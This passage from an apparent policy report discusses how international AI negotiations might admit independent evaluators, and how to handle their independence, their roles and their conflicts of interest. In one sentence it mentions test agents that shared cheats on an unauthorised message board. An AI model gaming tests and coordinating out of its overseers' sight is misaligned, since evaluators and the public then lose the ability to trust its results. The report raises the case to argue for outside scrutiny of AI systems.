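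Legal form is a poor test of independence. Uma Kalkar and Rumman Chowdhury both list affiliations with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and with a company, Humane Intelligence PBC. If a rule excluded companies, people in that position could properly apply through the foundation. States would learn more about an applicant's independence from a rule about who pays for the work than from one about how the applicant is registered.

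### Experts or stakeholders

Governments that want tight control over outsiders prefer to hear from them as experts. In the United Nations transcript, China's delegate argues that states should first decide on the topics and then choose experts to match, "instead of having experts telling us what topics we should discuss". He suggested that governments that want to hear from NGOs more freely could meet them in another conference room and adopt at home whatever they find useful.

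This would make outsiders easier to manage, but states would hear answers only to questions they already knew to ask. No delegate would have thought to ask whether OpenAI's test agents were sharing cheats on an unauthorised message board. Oman's delegate said more generally that outside parties can identify threats and that governments do not always have this information.

Evaluators have opinions and interests, as campaigners do, though they might welcome the label of expert because it sets them apart. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a dispute over what a dangerous-capability test should prove. Luca Righetti wants tests clear enough to persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a controlled trial of whether it would help non-experts make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply evidence that a model is safe. Two evaluators could therefore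 agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a company should be allowed to release the model. Evaluators also have an interest in a treaty that requires independent testing, because it would bring them more work.

Kalkar and colleagues sensibly propose that verifiers check systems against set requirements and leave others to decide which risks need regulation. Delegates should therefore treat an evaluator reporting a test result as an expert, and one arguing for a mandatory testing clause as a stakeholder. The same organisation can do both, provided delegates know which role it is speaking in.

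### Whether a technical track would sideline civil society

A separate track for evaluators could protect confidential information and allow time for detailed discussion, but civil society groups worry that the important decisions would move there too. Participants at the Global Network Initiative's session insisted that safety is not purely technical, and some wanted regionally diverse working groups with both technical and non-technical tracks. Egriselda López, then one of the Dialogue's co-chairs, acknowledged at the same event that Indigenous peoples, women's groups and environmental groups had been missing.

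The evaluation network's own guidance warns that automating scoring can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. That gives some reason to worry that a committee of testing specialists might likewise write standards for what its members already measure. The committee would then pay little attention to whether a family can appeal against a wrong decision, even if no one had decided to ignore the question.

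The opposite risk is that all groups attend every session and have no time to examine test methods. States could instead let rights groups help decide which harms evaluators should look for, and leave the testing to people with access to the system. Both tracks would have to report to the same plenary at the same stage of drafting. After what happened to HUDERIA in Strasbourg, evaluators have as much reason as rights groups to avoid a separate track that has no influence on the outcome.

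### Whether guaranteed access would drive major states away

Russia told the July session that it would not regard reports from the thematic groups as legitimate unless every state approved them. It might well leave or ignore an AI body that gave outsiders a right of access no government could remove. But it stayed in the cybercrime negotiations, which it had started, even though other states could outvote it. A state that wants an agreement may put up with observers it dislikes.

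The American record on admitting outsiders is mixed. The United States wanted them excluded from the Strasbourg drafting group but did not object to any in the cyber talks. It objects to the UN's AI bodies themselves, so stricter limits on observers would probably not bring it back. It also belongs to the evaluation network, which calls third-party evaluators "crucial".

A right to submit evidence and answer questions threatens governments much less than a seat in the drafting group. They may object more strongly to having to let outsiders test their companies' models, since most provisions in the study of twenty jurisdictions still allow self-assessment. If a treaty needs only a few powerful signatories, as an agreement between the United States and China would, commissioned evaluators acceptable to all parties seem more realistic than open observer status.

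### Evaluators that take developers' money

States that worry that developer-funded evaluators will soften their reports could exclude them. A bill in Ohio would license only evaluators that can show they are independent of the AI industry, according to Kalkar and colleagues. A total ban would be simple to apply, but it would remove many of the people who have worked closely with advanced models, and the remaining evaluators would still depend on developers for access.

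The risk from a conflict of interest depends on the evaluator's role. A developer-funded evaluator that speaks for four minutes as an observer can do little harm if delegates know who pays it. A technical panel could adopt the ozone panel's rules on conflicts of interest. An inspectorate should be stricter and never hire an evaluator to check the evaluator's own current or recent client, because other states would have to rely on the result. Conflicts are hardest to manage when evaluators advise a delegation, because no one can force a government to disclose who else pays its advisers.

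States should apply similar standards to themselves as they do to evaluators. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the UN's telecommunications agency, invited countries and organisations to help pay for hosting the first Dialogue. If an AI body accepted a developer's money for its conference, it would struggle to justify excluding an evaluator with a grant from the same company.
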